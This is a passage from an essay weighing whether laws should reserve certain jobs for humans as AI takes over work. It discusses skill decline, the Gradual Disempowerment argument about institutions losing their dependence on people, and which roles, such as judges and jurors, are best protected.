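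Work also gives people status, a routine and the sense that somebody needs them. A reserved role can provide these only if the holder's work matters, which isn't true of approving 18,000 decisions a day. People can also find meaning in activities that no rule reserves for humans, as amateur chess players do, although it is harder to feel needed when a machine would do the job better.

The argument from skills is more practical. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people will stop training for work they expect AI to take over, so human skill will decline even before AI does the work. Nobody would then be able to take over if the systems failed, or judge whether they were working properly. Having people nominally review AI's work doesn't solve this, because skills need practice. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009,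 the pilots mishandled a plane they could have flown safely, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. A hospital that wanted to preserve its doctors' skills would have to give them some cases to handle without AI, and accept somewhat worse results in those cases.

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they have always needed people to run them. Workers can strike, and governments that depend on taxes from wages have a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. If AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, both pressures weaken. People would still have votes, but companies that grow rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. This could happen without a hostile AI or a coup, because firms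 and governments would replace people where machines perform better, and those that refused would fall behind.

This theory explains a good deal, but dependence on people has never guaranteed that institutions treat them well. Slave economies depended completely on human labour. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they don't need, because pensioners vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer at the end of 2026 than it did when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, so the weak point is more likely the claim that political rights depend on economic usefulness.

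Even if the argument is right, it supports only some human-authorship rules. A role gives people influence if the institution has to stop when they refuse to do it. Hollywood's writers had that power in 2023. A doctor who signs 121,000 rejections in two months does not, because the work takes so little time that the employer can quickly find another doctor. Denying copyright to AI-generated pictures doesn't give illustrators that power either, since their customers can manage without them.

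Foreign competition is a further difficulty, as follows from Kulveit and colleagues' own reasoning. A country that requires human illustrators or programmers will lose business to countries that don't, because pictures and code cross borders easily. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Some roles are much less exposed. A foreign company can't sell verdicts to an American court, so a legislature could reserve the work of judges and jurors for humans without losing an industry. The public already objects to automating a judge's job, and twelve jurors who refuse to convict can stop a prosecution. Governments that want to stay dependent on their citizens would do better to start with roles like these than with illustration or prescription renewals.
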